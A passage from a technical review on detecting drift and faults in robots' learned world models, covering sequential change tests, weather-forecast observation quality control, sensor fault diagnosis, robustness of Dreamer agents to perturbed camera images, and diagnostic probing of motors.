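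The method assumes that readings within a run are independent and come from one distribution, and that the distributions of different runs are independent of each other. If these assumptions hold and the hazard is correct, the probabilities are exact, but the method does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats the hazard as just a sensitivity setting. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019) warns that badly chosen parameters lead to imprecise run lengths. Unlike a bare alarm, the run length also estimates when the change happened, and therefore which data the robot can still use.

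### Conformal test martingales

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that works even if a robot's errors are not bell-shaped and nobody knows what they will look like after a change. It assumes only that the readings are *exchangeable* as long as nothing changes, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Until something changes, the newest error is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the errors so far.

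The test bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. It starts with a capital of 1 and converts the rank of each new error to a number $p$ between 0 (the smallest error so far) and 1 (the largest). A simple bet on large errors multiplies the capital by $0.5 + p$. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the capital isn't expected to grow. It is then a *martingale*, and a theorem by Jean Ville shows that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. But if every new error is larger than nearly all earlier ones, the capital grows by almost half each time and passes 100 after about 12 readings.

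This guarantee holds however long the robot runs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no test with a finite average run length can offer it, because such a test will eventually raise a false alarm.

The delay in detecting a change grows with the time before it. Although the average factor is 1, the capital typically shrinks by about 4 per cent per normal reading, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain when the two are multiplied. After 200 normal readings the capital is about 0.0001, and reaching 100 then takes at least 34 large errors instead of 12. Vovk and colleagues also offer a CUSUM version, which divides the capital by its lowest earlier value. It reacts faster to changes late in a run, but guarantees only an average run length before a false alarm.

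Bhattacharyya and Ramdas keep the stronger guarantee by starting a new bet at every reading, with stakes that add up to no more than 1. A bet that starts just after the change has lost nothing yet. Its stake is small if the change comes late, but this adds a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In a simulation with a jump of 1.2 standard deviations, the median delay for the latest changes was about 350 times shorter than with the original test. (Adaptive conformal inference, a related method, adjusts the width of error bars instead of raising alarms.)

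### When normal errors come in runs

All three methods can fail if large errors tend to follow one another even when nothing is wrong. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found this pattern in software that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles. The errors alternated between a low mode in routine traffic and a high mode in complex situations. If the standardised error stays at 2 for six readings at a busy junction, a CUSUM score with the settings above reaches 9 and triggers an alarm, even though the model has not got worse.

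Guo and Su's detector therefore looks at pairs of successive errors, so that its baseline for normal driving includes how often the modes switch. It compares each block of 50 readings with pairs from the training data and applies a CUSUM to the difference. On recordings from three driving datasets, it reduced detection delay by 15 to 35 per cent at comparable false-alarm rates. The researchers created the changes artificially by shifting vehicle paths by about half a metre, which more than doubled the prediction error.

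*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) reports an even worse result for simulated walking and running robots, where CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95 per cent of cases without any drift. But Yang's CUSUM on a Dreamer agent, which used a different measure of error and a different baseline, raised no false alarm before the shift in three runs and detected the shift 200 to 1,000 frames after it happened. Hong's conclusion that the test is unsuitable for world models therefore goes too far.

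### Choosing the baseline

Standardising an error requires a baseline for normal error, which keeps changing as the agent learns. Suppose an engineer fixes the baseline at an average error of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent then learns to walk faster, which is harder to predict, and its error rises to 1.1. The standardised error is now 1, and the CUSUM raises an alarm at the seventeenth reading even though the world hasn't changed. A fixed baseline can also miss a real change. If further training lowers the error to 0.6, a weak motor could raise it back to 1.0 without any alarm.

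A *trailing baseline* follows the learning by recalculating the average and standard deviation from recent readings. Yang's uses the last 100 values and leaves out the newest five, so that a sudden change doesn't immediately become part of its own baseline. But a trailing baseline also follows slow changes in the world. If the error rises by 0.001 standard deviations per reading, the trailing average is always about 55 readings behind, so the standardised error stays near 0.055. After 3,000 readings the error is three standard deviations above its original level, and the test still registers almost nothing. Small jumps can disappear too, because the baseline absorbs them before the score reaches the threshold. Without noise, the CUSUM would respond as follows:

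| Change in the error | Alarm with a fixed baseline | Alarm with a trailing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 3 | 4th reading | 4th reading |
| Jump of 0.8 | 27th reading | never |
| Rise of 0.001 per reading | 626th reading | never |

Conformal tests have a similar weakness, because they rank each error among all earlier ones, including those since the change. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict wine quality on white wines, then gave them red wines. In some runs the test's capital rose steeply and then stopped growing, as errors on red wines stopped ranking as unusual.

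The robot can run both tests side by side. The trailing test catches sudden changes while the robot is learning, and the fixed test catches slow drift. If only the fixed test raises an alarm, the cause may be drift, learning or a new task. To help tell which, the robot can keep a frozen copy of its model and repeat a standard manoeuvre from time to time. If the frozen copy predicts the manoeuvre worse than it did a month ago, neither learning nor a new task can explain the change.

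A fixed reference also becomes unsuitable when a robot moves to new but harmless conditions, such as different terrain. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) names this as a core limitation of its detector for a robotic crane and suggests updating the reference periodically. Updating on a schedule would bring back the weakness of the trailing baseline, so it is safer to update only after a separate check finds nothing wrong.

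A detector with a fixed baseline can still miss slow drift. Hong added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and used the first 300 steps of each episode as the baseline. The detection rate rose abruptly from near 0 to near 100 per cent once the drift exceeded a certain speed. That critical speed varied about tenfold with the detector's settings on one robot but barely changed with the size of the world model, because a larger model's errors were smaller but also varied less under normal conditions. Episodes ended 700 steps after the drift began, so slow drifts had little time to accumulate, and longer episodes might well have lowered the critical speed.

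None of Hong's detectors detected an error that swung regularly between positive and negative. Hong attributes this to the two halves cancelling out, but that can't be the full explanation, because the detectors used squared prediction errors, which are never negative. Another possible reason is that the model also received the shifted readings as input, so a slowly changing offset affected both the prediction and the reading it was compared with.

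### Choosing what to test

The one-step prediction error is available soonest, but a small fault may barely change it. Suppose a weak motor makes a robot fall 1 cm short at every step, while random disturbances have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The one-step error shifts by only 0.5 standard deviations, which the CUSUM's slack cancels. Over 15 steps, the shortfall adds up to 15 cm, while the disturbances partly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation of only 7.7 cm, so the shift is 1.9 standard deviations. But the robot has to wait 15 steps to check each prediction. Successive 15-step comparisons also share 14 steps, so their errors are strongly correlated and the average run lengths calculated above no longer apply.

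The KL divergence between a Dreamer agent's prior and posterior covers everything in the latent state, including features that don't correspond to a named sensor reading, but it misses any change that the encoder leaves out of that state. An error in predicted reward relates most directly to the task, but it often comes late. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) reject reward as a signal because an agent may take many actions between rewards, and by the time rewards fall it may be too late to recover. For example, a brake fault doesn't affect a robot's reward before the robot uses the brake.

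Keeping the sign of the error can also help a test detect a change sooner. In the wine experiment, when Vovk and colleagues used one neural network, the median delay was 55 wines with signed errors and 88 with absolute errors. With another predictor, it was 156 with signed errors and 720 with absolute errors. A test based only on how far each wine's measurements lay from the training data needed 29 wines, but such a test also responds to changes that leave the predictions as accurate as before.

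Beddow and colleagues' system watches the crane with cameras and estimates hidden properties, such as motor strength, from its recent movements. It raises an alarm if this estimate departs from its normal value or if the world model's prediction error is unusually large. The world model makes its predictions using the crane's normal properties instead of the current estimate. If it used the current estimate, its predictions would account for a weakened motor, and part of the error that reveals the fault would disappear.

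In 240 runs of the real crane, the estimate worked best for detecting motors that had slowed to 75 or 50 per cent of their speed, which was within the training range. The prediction error worked better for motors that had slowed to 25 per cent or stopped, and for collisions with the load. On a detection measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.17, combining the two scored 0.93 with precise motion tracking and 0.77 with ordinary cameras. The best rival scored 0.90 and 0.61. Methods that used only prediction error scored 44 per cent lower on average with the noisier cameras.

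### Early detectors for learned world models

Much of the earlier work on unexpected changes came from SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how separate teams built the agents and designed the changes, so that nobody could tune an agent to a change in advance. The evaluators recorded how many trials contained a false alarm, how many had an alarm only after the change, and how long the agent took to detect the change. Good performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, because some agents used methods that the change didn't affect.

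Zollicoffer and colleagues built a detector into the second Dreamer that needs no threshold. Let $q$ be the posterior and $p$ the prior, and let $q_0$ and $p_0$ be the same distributions when the network's memory is empty. The detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The left side is the error of the forecast from memory. The right side measures how much the current image helps when there is no memory. If the three divergences are 2, 10 and 3, the left side is 2 and the right side is 10 − 3 = 7, so there is no alarm. A change in the world makes the forecast from memory worse and can make the image harder to interpret. The divergences might then be 8, 10 and 5. The left side is now 8 and the right side is 10 − 5 = 5, so the detector raises an alarm.

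In unchanged games and simulated control tasks, the new detector's false-positive rate was at most 1 per cent. An earlier detector called RIQN, which applies CUSUM to the errors of several predictors, averaged about 30 per cent. The new detector responded almost at once when the cars in the game Freeway became invisible, but took 90 to 113 steps to detect a change in the joint damping of a four-legged robot. RIQN was faster on a pole-balancing task, but its false-positive rate there was as high as 68 per cent, so delay alone is a poor basis for comparison. The new detector has no threshold, so an engineer can't accept more false alarms in exchange for a shorter delay.

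The detector also flags things that are merely unfamiliar. One agent had been trained to go through a door only from left to right, so its model had learned little about the door's other side. When the agent later saw that side, the detector flagged it as a change in the world. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy on this test from 49 to 91 per cent.

### A Dreamer agent that triggers its own adaptation

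Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, connected detection directly to retraining. They first train a DreamerV3 agent until it stops improving. In operation, its world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards at every step, and the system later compares them with what happened. For each measured variable $x$, the error is

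$$e_t = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} |\hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i}|.$$

Averaging over all variables gives the *observation residual*, and the same formula applied to rewards gives the *reward residual*. The system keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of both. If either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean, the agent starts training again on new data. Training stops when the residuals, the reward and several internal training measures have settled.

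Domberg and Schildbach tested the system on three robots. In a simulated two-legged walker, they halved the gear ratio of a random joint, and most measures were approaching their old values within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. In a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, they cut the speed of the actuators in one hind leg to a third. Its gait stabilised after about four minutes on average over nine runs, but in another run the measures never settled and the system stopped the attempt to adapt. When they moved an agent from simulation to a real model car, the observation residual rose immediately and the car crashed at first. Its driving became stable after about eight minutes, and its reward reached the level from simulation after roughly half an hour.

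The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slip. The reward fell by about 20 per cent, but the observation residual barely moved. The error in the predicted turning speed had a clear peak, which was hidden by averaging over all variables. The car still adapted by learning to drive a little more slowly. With ten variables whose errors are independent, a jump of 6 standard deviations in one of them moves the average by only 1.9 of the average's own standard deviations, which is below the alarm threshold. Testing each variable separately would catch such a jump, but ten tests produce about ten times as many false alarms unless the threshold is stricter.

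The alarm rule is the weakest part of the design. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a three-standard-deviation rule gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or every 18 seconds at the car's 20 readings per second. Neighbouring residuals overlap, so the real rate will differ, but the paper reports no false-alarm rates or detection delays and describes detection only as quick. The rolling baseline could also adjust to slow wear without raising an alarm, and the tests included only sudden changes.

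A robot's controller also has to tolerate drift long enough for a detector to catch it. In Hong's tests, a simulated one-legged hopper fell on average 25 steps after a moderately fast drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper was already fragile and fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift. Hong recommends outside monitoring for such robots, but an outside monitor that needs 50 readings would be just as late.

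## Telling a changed world from a faulty or falsified sensor

An alarm from a drift detector shows that a prediction and an observation disagree, but not which is wrong. A rule that discards every reading far from the prediction protects a robot's map from broken sensors, but it also discards the first evidence that someone has moved a pallet. Weather forecasters face the same dilemma, and in December 1999 such a rule led them to discard correct measurements of a violent storm.

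### Weighing a fault against a change

Suppose a robot's map has a pallet 5 metres ahead in a 20-metre aisle. The distance sensor is normally accurate to about 0.1 metres, but it reads 9 metres, and ordinary noise can't explain a gap that large. From past records, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone has moved the pallet since the last visit and a 1 per cent chance that the sensor is faulty. A moved pallet could be anywhere in the aisle, and a faulty sensor could give any reading up to 20 metres, so both explanations give a reading near 9 the same probability density, 1/20 or 0.05 per metre. Leaving aside the small chance that both have happened, Bayes' theorem gives

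$$P(\text{moved}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.05}{0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.05} = 0.67.$$

The odds of a change against a fault are 2 to 1, the same as before the reading, and a reading of 15 metres would also have left them unchanged. A larger innovation makes it more certain that there has been either a change or a fault, but in this example it doesn't help to tell which. The odds therefore depend only on the priors, which vary by object. If the robot had measured the distance to a wall, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of having moved, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 in favour of a fault.

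A second sensor can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose the robot also has a camera that estimates distance as accurately as the first sensor, has the same 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and fails independently. If the pallet has moved, the camera's estimate will be within 0.3 metres of the first reading about 96 per cent of the time. If the first sensor is faulty, the pallet is still at 5 metres. The camera's estimate can then be within 0.3 metres of the first sensor's 9-metre reading only if the camera is also faulty and its estimate happens to fall in that 0.6-metre stretch of the aisle, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003.

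| Camera estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Near 9 metres | Pallet has moved, about 6,400 to 1 |
| Near 5 metres | First sensor is faulty, about 1,600 to 1 |
| Near 12 metres | Pallet has probably moved (80 per cent), but either sensor could be wrong about where |

These odds depend heavily on the two sensors failing independently. If one fault in ten comes from a knock to a shared mast that shifts both readings equally, two readings of 9 metres favour a moved pallet by only 19 to 1. Reading the same sensor again helps even less, because it can rule out a passing glitch but not a lasting fault.

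### How forecasters check an observation

At ECMWF, an observation passes through several stages, which Holm (2014) lists in *Variational Quality Control*. Software makes preliminary checks, thins out dense data and removes instruments on a blacklist, which have performed badly over a long period. It then compares each remaining observation with the forecast and rejects it if

$$(y - \bar s)^2 > \alpha^2 (P + R),$$

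where $P$ and $R$ are again the forecast and observation variances and $\alpha$ is the tolerance in standard deviations. This is the normalised innovation squared with a cut-off. The final stage, variational quality control, adjusts the weight of the observations that remain during the analysis itself.

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, has used a Bayesian method to decide which observations to reject. Lorenc (2009) explains in *Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation* that every observation starts with a prior probability of containing a gross error, meaning that it is corrupt and worthless. The system updates this probability by comparing the observation with the forecast and then with neighbouring observations, and rejects the observation if the final probability exceeds 0.5.

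In one of Lorenc's examples, 3 per cent of observations contain gross errors, the forecast variance is 3 and the observation variance is 1. A gross error has a constant probability density of 0.02. The middle column below is calculated from these numbers. The last column uses a forecast variance of 15 instead, which might be more realistic near a storm.

| Gap between observation and forecast | Probability of gross error, forecast variance 3 | Probability of gross error, forecast variance 15 |
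|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 1% |
| 7 | 59% | 3% |
| 9 | 99% | 7% |

With a variance of 3, the system would reject a reading that is 7 units off, even though the reading is probably correct if the forecast is as uncertain as in the last column. The formula allows for a corrupt observation but not for a forecast error far larger than the stated variance implies, so the system treats every very large gap as an instrument error. Lorenc warns that this can make systems reject good observations in high-impact weather.

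Neighbouring observations can correct such mistakes. Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues (2000), in *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control*, describe a method used in NASA's assimilation system:

1. Mark an observation as suspect if its innovation exceeds two standard deviations, but don't reject it yet. About 4.5 per cent of good observations should exceed this limit by chance.
2. Predict what each suspect observation should be from the nearby observations that aren't suspect.
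3. Adjust the tolerance to local conditions. If the neighbours' innovations are typically twice as large as expected, double the tolerance from three standard deviations to six.
4. Accept the suspects that fall within the tolerance, use them as neighbours too, and repeat until nothing changes.

The third step makes the check lenient in a storm and strict in calm weather. In January 2000, the system marked 9.4 per cent of pressure readings from land stations as suspect but rejected only 1.2 per cent.

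### The storm of 27 December 1999

The storm, Martin, reached the French coast a day after another severe storm. According to Dee and colleagues, the French weather service Météo-France had predicted both reasonably well several days ahead. But its latest short-range forecast was very poor when Martin arrived, and a simple check against that forecast excluded many of the surface observations that could have corrected it.

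ECMWF had the same problem. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) examined ERA-Interim, an ECMWF reconstruction of past weather that used the older checks. Those checks rejected most pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hectopascals (hPa). A manual analysis showed that all the observations from France were correct. The reconstructed storm was too weak and too far east.

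Dee and colleagues repeated the analysis of the storm with fixed and with adaptive tolerances. With fixed tolerances, the midday analysis showed a weak low of 989.3 hPa over the Celtic Sea. The real centre was further south-west, where the check had rejected a whole cluster of readings. The lowest three of these averaged 974.2 hPa. By 18:00 the analysed low was 978.8 hPa, but the three lowest readings averaged 968.8 hPa. With adaptive tolerances, the check accepted nearly all of the suspect observations, and the analysed low deepened to 973.6 hPa. The check still rejected a ship's report of 879.8 hPa, which was clearly wrong.

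The adaptive check also failed when the evidence was newest. In the 06:00 analysis, it rejected seven ship reports that were probably accurate and showed pressures about 10 hPa lower than a few hours earlier. Dee and colleagues suggest that the model might have detected the developing storm sooner with these reports. Nearby buoys had measured a matching change in the wind, but the check compared pressures only with other pressures. If only a few isolated instruments observe an extreme event and all disagree with the forecast, the check has no neighbouring readings to rely on and rejects them all. A robot will often be in this position, because a single camera may be the only sensor that can see a pallet.

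### Giving outliers less weight

Instead of choosing between accepting and rejecting a reading, forecasters can reduce its weight. ECMWF has done this for many direct measurements since September 2009, using the *Huber norm*. In an ordinary 4D-Var analysis, the cost of missing an observation grows with the square of the miss, so one very wrong reading can pull the whole analysis towards it. With the Huber norm, the cost is

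$$\rho(x) = \begin{cases} x^2 & |x| \le c \\ 2c|x| - c^2 & |x| > c \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the miss in standard deviations of the observation error. Beyond $c$ the cost grows only in a straight line. Tavolato and Isaksen define an observation's weight as this cost divided by the ordinary one, $x^2$. With $c = 1$, a reading 2 standard deviations off has a weight of 0.75, one at 5 has 0.36 and one at 10 has 0.19. Under the previous method, the weight dropped abruptly to almost zero.

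Limiting the influence of outliers made it safer to admit them, so ECMWF relaxed its check against the forecast from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. The change was based on 18 months of data, in which Tavolato and Isaksen found few true gross errors after removing blacklisted instruments. Large differences between observations and the forecast mostly contained useful information, with exceptions such as Chinese aircraft that reported above-zero temperatures with a minus sign in spring 2007.

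When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the analysis of the storm Martin with the new method, every pressure reading had a weight of at least 16 per cent, and the analysed centre moved west to match the readings. The improvement was much smaller for the previous day's storm, partly because it was too small for the model's coarse grid. Its lowest analysed pressure fell from 978.0 to 976.9 hPa, but the lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa. Over three months of ordinary weather, the new method improved forecasts slightly in the northern hemisphere and made no clear difference in the southern.

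ECMWF hasn't fully settled how lenient to be. In a 2023 lecture, Healy (*In situ and actively sensed observations plus observation quality control*) asked whether ECMWF should return to the more conservative method, and mentioned Cyclone Mocha as a recent case where a large gap between observation and forecast caused problems.

### Bias correction and anchor observations

A sensor with a constant error can do more damage under lenient rules. In one of ECMWF's tests, an Antarctic station reported hourly pressures that were off by about 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. At first the check rejected nearly all of them. Then the gap between the reports and the forecast narrowed slightly, and a few reports passed with low weights. There were no nearby stations to offset them, so their small influences added up and pulled the analysis towards the station, which made its next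 reports look more plausible. After four more cycles, the forecast had moved by about 8 hPa. An automatic bias correction then removed the remaining 9 hPa, so the reports agreed with the wrong analysis.

Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the error only because they had a second analysis for comparison. The bias correction had applied only to gaps of up to 15 hPa. After they raised the limit to 25 hPa, the correction removed 17 hPa from the reports, and the station no longer distorted the analysis.

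For satellites, forecasters use *variational bias correction*, which treats an instrument's bias as another unknown in the 4D-Var cost function. For a single temperature $s$ and bias $b$, the function is

$$J(s,b) = \frac{(s-\bar s)^2}{2P} + \frac{(b-\bar b)^2}{2B} + \frac{(y-s-b)^2}{2R},$$

where $\bar b$ is the previous estimate of the bias and $B$ its variance. Suppose the forecast is 250 kelvin, the satellite measures 252, the previous bias estimate is 0, and both $P$ and $B$ are 1. If the satellite's random noise is negligible, the minimum divides the gap equally, giving a temperature of 251 and a bias of 1.

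An *anchor observation*, from an instrument that needs no bias correction, can settle how to divide the gap. If an anchor with a variance of 0.1 measures 250, the estimated temperature becomes 250.17 and the bias 1.83. If it measures 252, the temperature becomes 251.83 and the bias 0.17. One source of anchors is radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Healy notes that forecasters can use these measurements without bias correction, and that direct measurements, such as those from weather balloons, also help constrain the corrections for satellites. A model that is 2 kelvin too cold every day produces the same gap every day, and without an anchor the scheme gradually attributes all of it to the satellite.

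When a pallet appears to have moved, a robot can check whether walls and pillars appear to have moved too. A knocked distance sensor shifts the measured positions of the walls as well as the pallet, whereas a forklift moves only the pallet. This check requires an accurate estimate of the robot's own position and some part of the building that it can safely treat as fixed.

### Adapting to a sensor without diagnosing the fault

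Nuchkrua and Boonto's controller can adapt to drift in the sensors or the dynamics. Its model includes one matrix for how the state changes, one for the effect of commands and one for how the state produces sensor readings. At each step, the controller computes how improbable the new reading was, which the paper calls surprise, and adjusts the matrices by a limited amount to make such readings more probable.

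In one simulation, the dynamics stayed the same but the sensors drifted until one overstated its quantity by 35 per cent, with smaller errors from the other quantity mixed in. The controller resumed accurate tracking, while a controller with a fixed model had a lasting error. In separate simulations, the first controller also adapted to sudden and gradual changes in the dynamics.

The same surprise signal triggers the update in every case, and the controller does not explicitly diagnose what has changed. No simulation changed the sensors and the dynamics together. The readings may not be enough to tell which of the two has changed. A motor that is 35 per cent stronger and a sensor that reads 35 per cent too high lead to about the same readings, but the robot ends up in different places. If the sensor reads 35 per cent too low, a robot that stops when the reading reaches a safety limit of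 3 metres has travelled 4.6 metres.

### Discarding surprising inputs

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use surprise to reject observations. For a Dreamer agent with several sensors, they look for the set of sensors that minimizes the KL divergence between the agent's posterior and prior. The agent then acts on those sensors alone. During training, they randomly switch off sensors so that a missing input doesn't itself disrupt the model.

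The method generally preserved performance better than the alternatives in simulated driving and navigation tests with faults such as glare, blocked views, jitter and delayed images. One alternative was an agent that had trained with randomly missing sensors but couldn't choose which to ignore. At least one sensor was always free of faults in these tests.

This method could discard evidence of real change. Suppose a front camera shows a pallet in a new place, while a rear camera and the wheel sensors register nothing unusual. Dropping the front camera gives the lowest surprise, so the robot would ignore the only sensor that had detected the change. The novelty detector by Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues treats a rise in the same divergence as a sign that the world has changed. The sensor-dropping method can keep certain sensors permanently switched on, but then it could not drop one that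 failed.

For agents with a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues test each image by having the model reconstruct it without using its memory. The agent treats the image as suspect if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then tries to clean the suspect image and checks it again. If the image still fails, the agent relies on its own predictions until an image passes. On a simulated four-lane road, this method scored highest for every kind of noise shown.

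Because this test ignores memory, it checks whether an image looks familiar, not whether it matches the forecast. A familiar pallet in a new place could therefore pass. An image of an unfamiliar kind of object could fail, and the robot would then continue with predictions that omit the object. The paper lists new classes of objects alongside noise and transmission errors as possible disturbances, but its main experiments test only corrupted images, not real changes in the world. The researchers suggest that a vehicle could respond to rejected images cautiously, for example by pulling over, which would limit the harm from either mistake.

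### Deliberately falsified images

Someone who deliberately alters a sensor's images can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control tasks, with small changes to the camera images. They also varied when the changes occurred. On four of the tasks, the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, had these average scores, where 1 is the maximum:

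| Images altered | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.58 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.81 |
| Every second image | 0.77 |
| Every fourth image | 0.94 |
| Every sixth image | 0.96 |

The averages cover several strengths of disturbance, including none, and both random noise and deliberate changes. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and clean images limited the harm if they arrived often enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's recurrent memory. One altered image can distort the memory, which then affects how the agent interprets later, unaltered images. The experiments support this explanation but don't isolate the effect of memory, because each episode contained many altered images. A simulated walker that falls in the first half of an episode may also still be on the ground in the second half, even if its memory has recovered.

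The benchmark tested three defences that process each image before the agent receives it: JPEG compression, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it) and added random noise. Compression and filtering recovered part of the lost performance, but less when the attacker accounted for the defence. Added noise helped little and sometimes made results worse. Filtering can also blur details the agent needs, such as the thin pole in a balancing task. None of these defences compares one sensor with another.

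Comparing sensors also detects deliberate falsification less reliably than ordinary faults. In the pallet example, the odds reached 6,400 to 1 because two broken sensors would rarely agree by chance, but someone who can alter both sensors can make them agree every time. A second sensor then helps only if the same person can't tamper with it, for example if it is a ceiling camera on a separate network.

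## Deciding what to check and how often

Comparing sensors helps only if at least one of them registers the change. Suppose a warehouse robot tows trolleys with its lifting fork lowered, and the fork's motor loses half its strength. The sensor readings will look the same as they would with a healthy motor until the robot has to lift a pallet. To find the fault sooner, the robot has to move the fork as a test.

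### Changes that leave no trace

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change *dormant*. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy the robot currently follows. Let $\mathbb{P}_{0,T}^{\pi_0}$ be the probability distribution of everything it observes and does up to time $T$ if nothing has changed, and $\mathbb{P}_{i,T}^{\pi_0}$ the same distribution if part $i$ has changed. The change is dormant under $\pi_0$ if

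$$\mathbb{P}_{0,T}^{\pi_0} = \mathbb{P}_{i,T}^{\pi_0}$$

for every $T$ from the change until the next task. Anything the robot could calculate from its observations then has the same distribution in both cases, so no passive drift test can do better than guess, however much data the robot collects.

A change is dormant if the policy never reaches a situation where the changed part matters. For example, a motor of strength $g$ turns a command $a$ into an effect of $g \times a$, so if the command is always 0, the effect is 0 whatever $g$ is. If the robot does use the motor, but with a tenth of the usual force, a fault in it shifts the prediction error by only a tenth as much and takes about a hundred times as long to detect.

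The same reasoning applies to the state of the world, as with the pallet in an aisle that the robot always avoids.

### Choosing a probe

Nguyen and Huynh's robot has some time before it learns its next task. It can use this time for a limited number of *probes*, short test movements that each exercise one part. The method assumes that at most one part has changed, and it selects the probe $q$ with the largest value of

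$$\frac{\rho(b) - \mathbb{E}[\rho(b')]}{\omega_q}.$$

Here $b$ is the robot's belief about which part is faulty, if any, and $b'$ is its belief after the probe. The risk $\rho$ is the expected loss from acting on a belief, with more weight on parts that future tasks are likely to need, and $\omega_q$ is the cost of the probe.

For example, suppose the fork has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would cost 100 if undetected, and the brake has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that would cost 1,000 if undetected. The risks are 5 and 20. Suppose also that a probe always reveals the fault and the robot can then fully compensate for it. If the fork probe costs 1 and the brake probe costs 10, they reduce the risk by 5 and 2 per unit of cost, so the robot tests the fork first.

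To interpret a probe, the robot compares the response with two predictions, one for a healthy part and one for a part with a reference fault, which in most of the tests is a motor at 35 per cent strength. Suppose a healthy fork would rise 10 cm, a fork with the reference fault would rise 3.5 cm, and the real fork rises 5 cm. The real fork rises 5 cm less than a healthy one, and a fork with the reference fault would rise 6.5 cm less, a ratio of 0.77. Since the reference fault removes 65 per cent of the motor's strength, the estimated strength is 1 − 0.77 × 0.65 = 0.5.

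The method locates the fault before estimating its size. It sorts each response into one of five categories, then updates its belief about the location using how often healthy and faulty parts produced that category in calibration runs. The exact ratio updates the size estimate only if the category is more likely for a faulty part than for a healthy one. This condition, which the paper calls a gate, keeps random variation in a healthy part from producing a confident estimate of a fault. The size estimate doesn't affect the location estimate or the choice of diagnostic probes. Nguyen and Huynh prove that, as a result, even a badly wrong model of fault sizes can't change which part the robot identifies.

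### Deploying or falling back

If the probes raise an alarm, the robot can do up to two more test runs to refine the estimated strength. It then scales up its commands to compensate. A motor known to be at half strength needs commands twice as large. If its strength is 40 or 60 per cent with equal probability, the best factor is the expected strength divided by the expected squared strength, 0.5/0.26 = 1.92.

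An ensemble of world models then predicts how well the corrected policy would do on each possible task, given the remaining uncertainty about the fault. From the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these predictions, the method calculates a lower bound on the return:

$$L = \mu - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma$$

If the predictions are well calibrated, the return falls below $L$ with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the shape of the distribution. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $L$ is three standard deviations below the mean. The robot uses the corrected policy if $L$ is at least 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and otherwise switches to a fallback. If the mean were 0.95, the robot would use the corrected policy with a standard deviation of 0.03 ($L$ = 0.86) but not 0.04 ($L$ = 0.83). In the main experiments the fallback was the uncorrected policy, though a real robot might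 refuse the job instead.

In tests on four simulated robots, the return fell below the bound in 15.4 per cent of cases, more than the intended maximum of 10 per cent. The bound also ignores physical limits. In a simulated power grid, compensating for a weak generator sometimes required changing its output faster than the generator allowed.

### Where probing helped and where it gained little

Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with seven other ways of choosing probes, all with the same probes, calibration data and fallback. The main tests used six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with one unused motor reduced to 35 per cent strength in most trials. The table gives the best rival separately for each measure:

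| Robot | Motors that could be faulty | Faults detected | Best rival | Return | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |

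The humanoid's low detection rate is unsurprising because the robots had time for only about three to seven probes between the fault and the next task, too few to test 16 motors.

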